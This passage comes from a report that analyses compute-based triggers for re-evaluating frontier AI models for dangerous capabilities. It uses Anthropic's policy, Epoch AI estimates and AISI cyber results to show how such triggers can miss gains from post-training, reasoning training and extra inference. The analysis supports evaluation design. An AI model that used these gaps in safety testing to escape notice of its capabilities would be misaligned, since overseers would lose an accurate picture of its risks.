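If each full evaluation takes about a month, a six-month interval leaves the evaluation team five months between rounds to study what went wrong and build better tests, while a three-month interval leaves only two. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule left too little time to work on its evaluation methods.

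Planning for the early end of the range makes sense. Testers who are ready two months too soon can use the time to improve their tests, but if the trigger fires two months before they are ready, the developer has to pause training or let the model's effective compute grow while it waits. At the average rate of 15x a year, effective compute grows by another factor of about 1.6 in two months, which is more than the whole allowance for growth and elicitation in Anthropic's original buffer.

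Test designers have to cover roughly the same range of ability whether a 4x trigger fires after three months or fifteen, because effective compute has grown by the same amount. A short interval gives them less time to replace a test that has become too easy, while a long one means they must allow for more progress in elicitation. Post-training enhancements would be worth about 1.3x after three months and almost 4x after fifteen, at Anthropic's estimate of threefold gains a year. This is a good reason to keep a time limit alongside the compute trigger when compute is flat.

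### Forecasting inside a single run

The yearly formula describes growth from one model to the next. Within a run that uses a constant number of chips at a constant speed, compute grows in a straight line, and the developer can forecast a trigger more directly:

day of the trigger = length of the run × K / F

where F is the finished model's effective compute as a multiple of the reference model's. Take a 100-day run that ends at ten times the reference model's training compute. If algorithms have not changed, it reaches 4x on day 40. If the new model's algorithms are three times as efficient, the same run ends at 30x. It then reaches 4x on day 13 and, counting from the checkpoint tested at that point, another fourfold increase, to 16x, on day 53.

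A forecaster who used the yearly formula would miss both dates. At the average rate of 15x a year, effective compute only about doubles in 100 days, so they would expect no trigger during the run.

The next table shows what happens if the developer has misjudged the efficiency gain. In every row the run lasts 100 days and uses ten times as many operations as the reference model.

| Efficiency gain | Finished model | Reaches 4x | Reaches 16x | Growth after the last trigger |
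|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10x | Day 40 | Never | 2.5x |
| 2x | 20x | Day 20 | Day 80 | 1.25x |
| 3x | 30x | Day 13 | Day 53 | 1.9x |
| 6x | 60x | Day 7 | Day 27 | 3.75x |

Suppose the developer expects a threefold gain and gets a sixfold one. The first trigger fires only six days early, but the second fires on day 27, while the testers are still working on the first evaluation. They had expected about ten days between finishing one evaluation and starting the next.

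The last column shows a gap in a pure growth trigger. In all four cases the finished model has less than 4 times the effective compute of the last checkpoint that set off the trigger, so the trigger alone does not require a full evaluation of the model the developer will release. In the bottom row the ratio is 3.75. The developer can close this gap by testing slightly early. For a run that ends at 30x, three evaluations spaced about 3.1x apart would fall on days 10, 32 and 100, and the last would cover the finished model. But if the first evaluation took a month, it would still be running when the second began, so the developer would need a second team or a short pause.

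Runs do not always proceed at a constant speed. Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips during a run. If the number of chips doubles on day 50 and the run still ends at 10x on day 100, it reaches 4x on day 55, rather than on day 40 as it would at a constant speed. The developer should therefore base the forecast on the operations it plans to complete by each date. It can then correct the forecast every week using its own records.

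### Why a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model

These calculations treat a checkpoint as equal to a finished model trained with the same amount of compute. The checkpoint often performs worse because it was saved before the final stage of training, when many developers shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters, which usually lowers the loss.

Suppose that, as a result, every checkpoint in the 10x run performs as if it had used a quarter less compute. A developer that measures effective compute from performance will not measure 4x until day 53, when the run has used 5.3 times the reference model's operations. The missing performance then appears near the end of the run, after the evaluation. The developer can also forecast from the number of operations and the efficiency gain it expects, and start testing on whichever date comes first.

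Post-training can widen the gap much further. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. This rough estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. But a checkpoint that has not had this training may look weaker than a reference model that has, even if the checkpoint had several times as much pretraining. A fair comparison needs either two models with only pretraining or two with similar post-training.

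Reproducing the final post-training recipe on a checkpoint is hard during a training run. Epoch AI points out that this kind of post-training needs many experiments, which take more time and compute on a large new model. It also needs a lot of high-quality data, which developers have to design and collect. Testers who have a month for the whole evaluation are unlikely to manage this, so they have to estimate how much the recipe would add to the model's capabilities and should include that estimate in the safety buffer.

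### Why an industry average misleads for one developer

The fivefold annual trend follows the largest models from many companies, but an individual developer's compute rises in steps. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. At 5x a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. Ignoring algorithmic improvements, a forecaster who used the average rate would expect a 4x trigger about every ten months. If the developer instead made the hundredfold jump in one 100-day run at the end of that period, no trigger would fire for two and a half years, and then three would fire on days 4, 16 and 64 of the run.

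Training compute can also fall from one model to the next. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This spending covers experiments as well as the final training run, so a growing budget does not mean that the next model will be larger.

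The models with the most compute are not always the most capable. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which implies growth of under 1.6x a year. If algorithmic progress adds a threefold gain each year, it would take about eleven months or longer for the effective compute of such models to grow 4x, compared with six months if training compute grew fivefold a year.

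Company-level trends help only a little. Up to May 2024, Epoch AI found yearly growth of 5x at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x at Meta. The interval for OpenAI was 3x to 10x, so a 4x trigger could be anywhere from about 7 to 15 months away. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year in 2026 and OpenAI's 3x.

Outsiders may not know how much compute a developer has now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If its training runs grew in proportion to its chips, this uncertainty alone would shift a forecast by about four months at the average growth rate.

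A company's past growth may also be a poor guide to its future growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's total supply of AI compute because they still use a limited share of it. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the industry makes. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. A developer whose training runs grew at that rate would reach a 4x trigger in about 18 months.

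The developer can forecast the date from its own schedule, because it knows when its next run will start, how many chips the run will use and when new data centres will open. It needs the industry average only for the period beyond its current plans.

### Anthropic's forecasts of test results

Anthropic's 2025 policy required every full evaluation to include informal forecasts of the next round's results, not its date. Anthropic asked for estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and of how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round began.

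The second estimate depends on the date forecast, but a developer could correctly predict the week of the next test and still have little idea whether the model would be safe by then. Suppose a model succeeds at 5 per cent of attempts on a dangerous task, and the next evaluation is due after a fourfold increase in effective compute. On the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 3, its success rate will be about 24 per cent at that evaluation. With a slope of 1.5 it will be about 11 per cent, and with a slope of 6 about 66 per cent.

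Anthropic described these as "open research questions". That caveat was reasonable, but it left the requirement weak, because testers could meet it with a general impression. A stronger rule would have required them to record a predicted score for each test and compare it with the actual score in the next round, which would have shown how accurate their forecasts were.

An informal forecast could still affect what Anthropic did. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic judged the model far enough below the lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need only ASL-2 safeguards. But the model had improved on some bioweapons-related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, it decided to put the ASL-3 protections in place for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that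 the model needed them. Anthropic could decide this without an exact date or score, because it only had to think the threshold might be close enough that waiting for the next evaluation would leave too little time to prepare.

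## How closely do dangerous capabilities follow compute?

Forecasts of test results assume that a model's ability to do dangerous tasks rises with compute along a known curve. That assumption depends on three links: more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss goes with higher scores on general tests, and higher general scores go with more ability to cause harm. A developer that counts operations knows the number before training begins, but needs all three links to predict the model's ability to cause harm from it. Effective compute relies on fewer links because the developer works it out from loss or test scores, and so can't measure it until there is a model to test.

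### Compute and loss

The evidence is strongest for the effect of compute on loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law with separate terms for model size and training data.

The number of operations does not determine a model's loss, because a developer can divide the same compute between size and data in different ways. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, its reducible loss is about 0.26. The same compute would give the lowest reducible loss, 0.23, with about 36 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model does only as well as an optimally divided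 model with half its compute.

Developers often train a small model for longer, even when a larger one could reach the same loss with fewer operations, because small models are cheaper to run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by converting each model's operations into the smallest number of operations that would have achieved the same loss. Under a plain count, a developer that switched to smaller models trained for longer could double its count with no improvement in loss.

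### Loss and test scores

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, seemed absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Abrupt jumps would be a problem for any trigger based on compute growth, because a model could fail at a dangerous task in one evaluation and be good at it by the next.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in models' abilities came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a correct answer 3 per cent of the time. If its accuracy per token rises to 70 per cent and then 90 per cent, its score rises to 17 per cent and then 59 per cent. The model has improved steadily, but its score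 appears to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the scores of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size.

This is only partly reassuring about dangerous capabilities. Someone following instructions for a weapon may need every step to be right, so an all-or-nothing score can reflect the real danger better than partial credit does. Partial credit is still useful to a developer, since it can reveal progress while the all-or-nothing score is near zero.

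*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) tried to predict the scale at which an ability would suddenly appear. It found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and it used the size of this shift to estimate when larger models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases, the method could predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Anthropic's trigger is also a fourfold increase in compute, so the method could sometimes predict about one evaluation ahead. A developer relying on it for safety would need to know beforehand in which cases it works.

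Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the published scores of existing models instead of training new ones, an approach they called observational scaling laws. They reduced the scores to three weighted combinations, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, the first combination alone accounts for around 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and a model's score on an individual benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its general capability rises. A single number therefore predicts many abilities fairly well, but evaluators have to test members of a new model family on several benchmarks before they can place that family on the curve.

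### How much of a score compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from other causes. They used the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They explained the log-odds of each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer, and treated what remained as specific to the individual model.

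Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation across all 809 models, and about 45 per cent among those from major developers. Developer effects accounted for 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the sample, and industry-wide progress for 3 to 10 per cent. The remaining 32 to 47 per cent reflected differences between individual models.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, other things being equal. A fourfold increase therefore raises them by about 0.48, enough to take a model from 50 per cent to 62 per cent, or from 10 per cent to 15 per cent. This slope is much shallower than the 1.5 to 6 in the earlier examples of alert scores. Dangerous tasks may well have steeper curves than a broad exam, but the comparison suggests that a fourfold step would be hard to see in a single test score.

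The differences between individual models are large compared with such a step. After allowing for compute, developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve and a developer's successive models are independent draws from it, a model with four times its predecessor's compute would have about a 75 per cent chance of scoring higher, and one with sixteen times the compute about a 91 per cent chance. The real odds should be better, because successive flagship models probably resemble each other more than two random models from a company's range do.

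Specialized skills vary more. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, which lowers the 75 per cent to about 68 per cent. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematical ability. Biology and hacking are specialized skills too, and a developer that works hard on coding may also improve a model's hacking.

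The same study also provides some of the best evidence that performance follows compute. At the frontier, scale explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and its share of the top model's score rose from 77 per cent in the first period to 88 per cent in the last. This is compatible with a 41-fold difference in efficiency because the compute of the top-scoring models grew by a factor of roughly 5,000. The efficiency difference is small relative to that growth, but it is ten times as large as a fourfold trigger. Compute can therefore explain most of the progress over several years and still be a poor guide to the difference between one model and the next.

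The top end of the frontier comparison is also uncertain, because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameter and token counts, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4.5, their last top-scoring model.

### Forecasting scores before a model exists

Pimpale and colleagues tested several predictors on 38 models that had scores on six general benchmarks. They fitted each predictor to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' scores. One predictor was a combined benchmark score, similar to the first of Ruan and colleagues' three, which they calculated without the benchmark they wanted to predict. Another was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

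| Predictor | When a developer knows it | Typical error in the predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score on other benchmarks | After testing the model | 6.8 percentage points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | After people have compared its answers | 8.0 points |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | 10.2 points |
| Release date | Before training, as a plan | 14.6 points |

The predictors that require a finished or nearly finished model, including the combined score and effective compute, are more accurate than those available in advance.

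Release date became a better predictor than compute when Pimpale and colleagues considered only frontier models and forecast the scores from start to finish. The best method used the release date to predict the combined score, and that score to predict the benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when the same method started from compute. Later frontier models have better algorithms as well as more compute. The test included few frontier models, so the differences are noisy, but the result gives some support to the developers who added a time limit to their compute triggers.

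For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues had to use dates, because developers no longer disclosed the training compute of most frontier models. They predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from the release date, and from the ratings they predicted scores for January 2026 on two tests of AI agents, which work through a task with tools:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, they expected 54 per cent with a simple scaffold and 87 per cent with the best elicitation.
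- On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 55 per cent and 66 per cent.

The software forecast was reasonably accurate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, about 6 points below the forecast for strong elicitation and within the method's 9.5-point error on older models. However, the forecast range was wide, from 54 to 87 per cent. Much of that width comes from elicitation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with the simple scaffold and 62 per cent with the best public one. A developer could therefore know a model's compute exactly and still be unsure of its score by about 30 points.

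### Testing the trigger on real models

Another way to judge a compute trigger is to check whether it prompts re-evaluation only when a developer's next model is much more capable, and does so reliably. This requires estimating each model's compute and measuring its capability separately.

Epoch AI has published compute estimates for models above 10²⁵ operations. It also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures capability by combining scores from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

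A rise of 5 points on the index is a sensible standard for a large change. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can usually complete. A fourfold increase in compute also raises the score by close to 5 points if the training method stays the same. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 53 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 13.6 points higher, or about 4.8 points for each fourfold increase.

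The table applies a fourfold trigger to the plain count of operations, using Epoch AI's 2026 scores.

| Developer and models | Growth in training compute | Change in ECI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama 3-70B to Llama 3.1-405B | 6x | +6.4 | Hit |
| xAI: Grok-2 to Grok 3 | 15x | +8.3 | Hit |
| xAI: Grok 3 to Grok 4 | About 1.1x | +7.8 | Miss |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Probably less than 1x | +12.4 | Miss |
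| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1x | +7.5 | Miss |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | About 4x | +1.2 | False alarm |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 0.5x to 2.4x | +2.6 | Correctly silent |
| Alibaba: Qwen2-72B to Qwen2.5-72B | 2.6x | +3.7 | Correctly silent |

The trigger caught two of the five large improvements. At xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4 each improved on their predecessor by almost the same amount, but with very different increases in compute. Grok 3 used fifteen times as much as Grok-2, while Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, hardly more than Grok 3.

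A 2x trigger would still have missed all three cases, because compute barely grew in any of them, and it would have added a false alarm for Qwen2.5. A 6x trigger would probably have avoided the false alarm for Claude Opus 4 and only just caught Llama 3.1. The multiple determines how often a developer tests when its compute is growing, but no multiple will trigger a test for an improvement that needs no extra compute.

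Eight pairs are too few for a reliable success rate and are not a random sample, because they include only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. The capability scores are also uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the two Llama models overlap slightly, and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 overlap by more than half their width. However, an earlier edition of the index, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives the same result for every pair, even though Llama 3-70B's score differs by more than 3 points between the editions.

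The compute estimates are a bigger weakness. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 6 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute, so the model counted as a false alarm may not have reached the trigger. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on Anthropic's remarks about its cost, which were similar to those about its predecessor.

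Epoch AI estimated the compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are useless for testing whether compute predicts capability, because they rest on the assumption that it does. The figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.5 appears to be one of them, and it doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's other estimates. If GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, it used roughly 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 used more than GPT-5, which would put GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶. Estimating compute from benchmark scores understates the compute of a large model whose scores are disappointing.

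### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is the largest miss in the table. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.6 on the index, and GPT-5, released that August, scores 150.0. If GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI said in September 2025, a plain compute trigger set at any multiple above one of GPT-4.5's compute would not have fired.

The seriousness of the miss depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. Between the two releases, OpenAI released o3, which scores 147.1. If OpenAI had fully evaluated o3, GPT-5 would have been only 2.9 points above the last tested model, and not triggering a re-evaluation would have been correct. The large gain would then have come with o3 and its predecessor o1, for which Epoch AI has no numerical compute estimates.

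Dangerous capabilities could again follow training compute more closely. Epoch AI expected a reversal because developers had been scaling up the post-training behind reasoning models, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon take a substantial share of a model's training compute, and further growth would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders cannot readily check this, because developers have not disclosed the training compute of their closed models from 2026. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) had already left out o1 and many of the other best-performing models for lack of compute estimates.

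### Accuracy and advance warning

A trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured from benchmark scores, would have worked better on these pairs, because it would have fired each time. At 4.8 index points per fourfold increase in compute, GPT-5's score corresponds to about 37 times GPT-4.5's compute, Grok 4's to about 10 times Grok 3's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to about 9 times its predecessor's.

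That success is partly circular, because the calculation converts a rise in test scores into a multiple of compute, and a large rise in scores is what the trigger is supposed to detect. It shows that effective compute can register a gain from any source once someone has measured it, but not that anyone would have predicted the gain. The version in Anthropic's 2025 policy would have registered less of the gain, because it measured pretrained models, before the post-training that produced much of GPT-5's improvement.

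To get advance warning from effective compute, a developer has to forecast gains in efficiency, and part of those gains is fairly regular. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress had multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods in their data. Spread evenly between the midpoints of those periods, that is about 3.5x a year, close to the usual estimate for pretraining. A developer can plan for a trend like this, but the 41-fold differences between individual models are much harder to plan for because, by definition, compute, date and developer do not explain them. Staff will know some of the reasons for a model's gain from small experiments, such as better data or a new training method, but they have to test the model to find out how much it gained.

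The plain compute count is most useful for planning evaluations, but performance is a better guide to whether they are needed. A developer that plans a run at fifteen times its last model's compute can be fairly confident that it will need a full evaluation, and can book testers months ahead. If the next run will use the same compute as the last, the developer can't cancel the evaluation on that basis, and has to test checkpoints to find out whether the model has improved.

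### From general ability to cyberattacks

A high general score does not guarantee strength in a particular skill. GPT-4.5 scores 3.3 points higher on the index than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than that Claude model.

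The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures cyber capability directly. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its test suites has self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI measured how long human experts need for over a third of the tasks and estimated the time for the rest. From these times, it calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

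In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

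These revisions would have mattered to a developer with a fourfold trigger, which fires about every six months at average growth rates. By the next evaluation, a 16-minute horizon would reach about 27 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, or about 39 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. The two models released in spring 2026 exceeded even the faster projection.

The size of their lead is very uncertain. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI could not tell from the suite where either model would begin to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

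Other evidence also points to a real jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a software weakness). But on the general index, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 only 2.2 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven weeks earlier. A developer that measured effective compute from general benchmarks might therefore have seen no reason to fully evaluate GPT-5.5, even though its cyber results were far above AISI's trend.

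These results don't show how cyber capability depends on compute, because AISI plotted them against time and the developers have not said how much compute either model used. Counting only new models can also miss gains in capability. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. This version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can noticeably change its estimate of what frontier systems can do. A new checkpoint is unlikely to have used four times the compute of the last one, so a trigger set at that multiple would probably miss such a change.

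### Biology

Evidence about biological weapons is harder to compare with compute because the most informative public results are decisions about safeguards rather than scores on a common scale. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 is the most relevant to the detector test. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the lower of its two weapons thresholds for every earlier model, but it could not do so for this one, so it released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections.

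Claude Opus 4 is barely ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the general index, so the compute trigger's alarm counts as false in the table. But a full evaluation at that point was worthwhile, because it led testers to a different conclusion about biology. A general index can make a useful evaluation look unnecessary, just as it can hide a jump in hacking ability.

Anthropic's decision to apply added protections to Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence that extra compute made the model more dangerous. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for those protections, and it had already planned them after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on bioweapons-related tasks with about the same compute as its predecessor.

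## Which gains in capability does a compute trigger miss?

Many models besides Claude 3.7 Sonnet have improved without much extra pretraining. A developer can strengthen a finished model with reinforcement learning, give it more inference compute, connect it to tools, fine-tune it on chosen examples, or train it on a stronger model's answers. Most of these methods add little to the count of operations, and some add nothing.

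In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of how much such methods improve a model's capabilities. They call the methods post-training enhancements and define the term broadly enough to include a better prompt, which involves no training.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Enhancements are hard to compare because researchers test them on different benchmarks. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten extra points on a general-knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

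1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to do as well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute. The calculation assumes that developers split compute optimally between model size and data.

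Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, and those results often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. There was no significant gain on translation, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

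Other estimates rest on the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On one mathematics test, using about 200 times as much compute raised the score by 20 points. A better way of training the program that checks answers raised it by 8 points, so the improvement was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-off training for an enhancement typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The table gives some of the estimates.

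| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1 per cent | 1x |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding test | None | 80x |
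| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05 per cent | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on science, more than 67 on hard mathematics | 10 per cent | 1x |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers (Orca) | About 10 | 2.5 per cent | 1x |

Even the one that uses the most compute would raise a plain count of operations to only 1.1 times the reference. The low cost also lets people outside the company make these improvements. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.01 to 1 per cent of that would cost $5,000 to $500,000. A developer's compute records would not include the compute that a customer or a thief used to improve the model.

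Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. Researchers who publish an enhancement tend to choose benchmarks on which it performs well. Some of the larger models used for comparison had too little training data for their size, which made the enhancements look better. The gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller when the team repeated the calculation with newer models. A very large gain can also mean that extra pretraining barely helps on that test. For Minerva with a voting method added, the straight-line assumption gave an implausibly high gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark.

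The gains are also narrower than those from pretraining, so a gain of 20 does not make a model as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. But a model that improves only at chemistry may still become more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suspected that several enhancements used together on one task are worth much less than the product of their separate gains.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

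The largest recent gain came from a method newer than Davidson and colleagues' survey. A developer gives a pretrained model hard problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, with answers that a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to reason more effectively and to make good use of much longer reasoning. OpenAI introduced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

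Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Across several benchmarks and models the gain was around 10x, but the estimates for Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors, so a plain count of training compute would have risen to at most 1.2 times the reference while performance rose as if compute had grown about tenfold.

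Part of that gain comes from thinking for longer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, assuming that the model was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and found that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If together they multiplied effective compute by 10, each multiplied it by about 3.2. A tester who measured effective compute only without extended reasoning would find a 3.2x gain, too small to set off a fourfold trigger, while users who turned extended reasoning on would get the full 10x.

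Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain because it had few data points and ignored other improvements in algorithms. Its evidence that the gain was broad is better, since only about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement. The gain also extended to biology. According to METR, OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini as a medium risk because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats.

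### More inference compute

A model can also do better without further training if its user lets it reason for longer, or has it attempt a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Davidson and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model. The smaller version had 300 million parameters and made a million attempts at each problem, while one thirty times larger made a thousand. The smaller version solved more problems, although the larger one had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

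Reasoning models also score much higher when given more inference compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reports that a hundredfold increase often raises a score from about 20 to about 80 per cent, as it did for o1 on a mathematics competition, though some models level off earlier on some tests. If the score follows a logistic curve, testers who spend a tenth of what an attacker would spend could measure about 50 per cent when the attacker would get 80.

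Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the shift from pretraining to inference might have profound effects on AI governance. His later report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord was discussing fixed legal thresholds, but a trigger based on growth in training compute would also miss this gain, because training compute has not changed. Getting the same gain from training would take a thousand times more compute, almost enough to set off a fourfold trigger five times in a row.

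The example is extreme. Ord notes that with current techniques, performance often reaches a plateau that no amount of extra inference can get past, and that overcoming it takes substantial research. He also cites earlier work suggesting that ten times the inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pretraining. Raising a model's token limit tenfold might therefore be equivalent to an increase in pretraining just below a fourfold trigger or well above it.

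Cost restrains ordinary users more than it restrains attackers. A hundredfold rise in the price of each answer is a large expense for someone who runs a model a million times a day. Ord points out that someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks, and can afford to spend heavily on those. Average use is therefore a poor guide to how much inference compute testers should allow.

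Ord does not conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models are still likely to be those trained with the most compute. This is a better argument for a legal threshold than for a re-evaluation trigger, which also has to detect changes in how much inference a model gets.

### Tools and scaffolding

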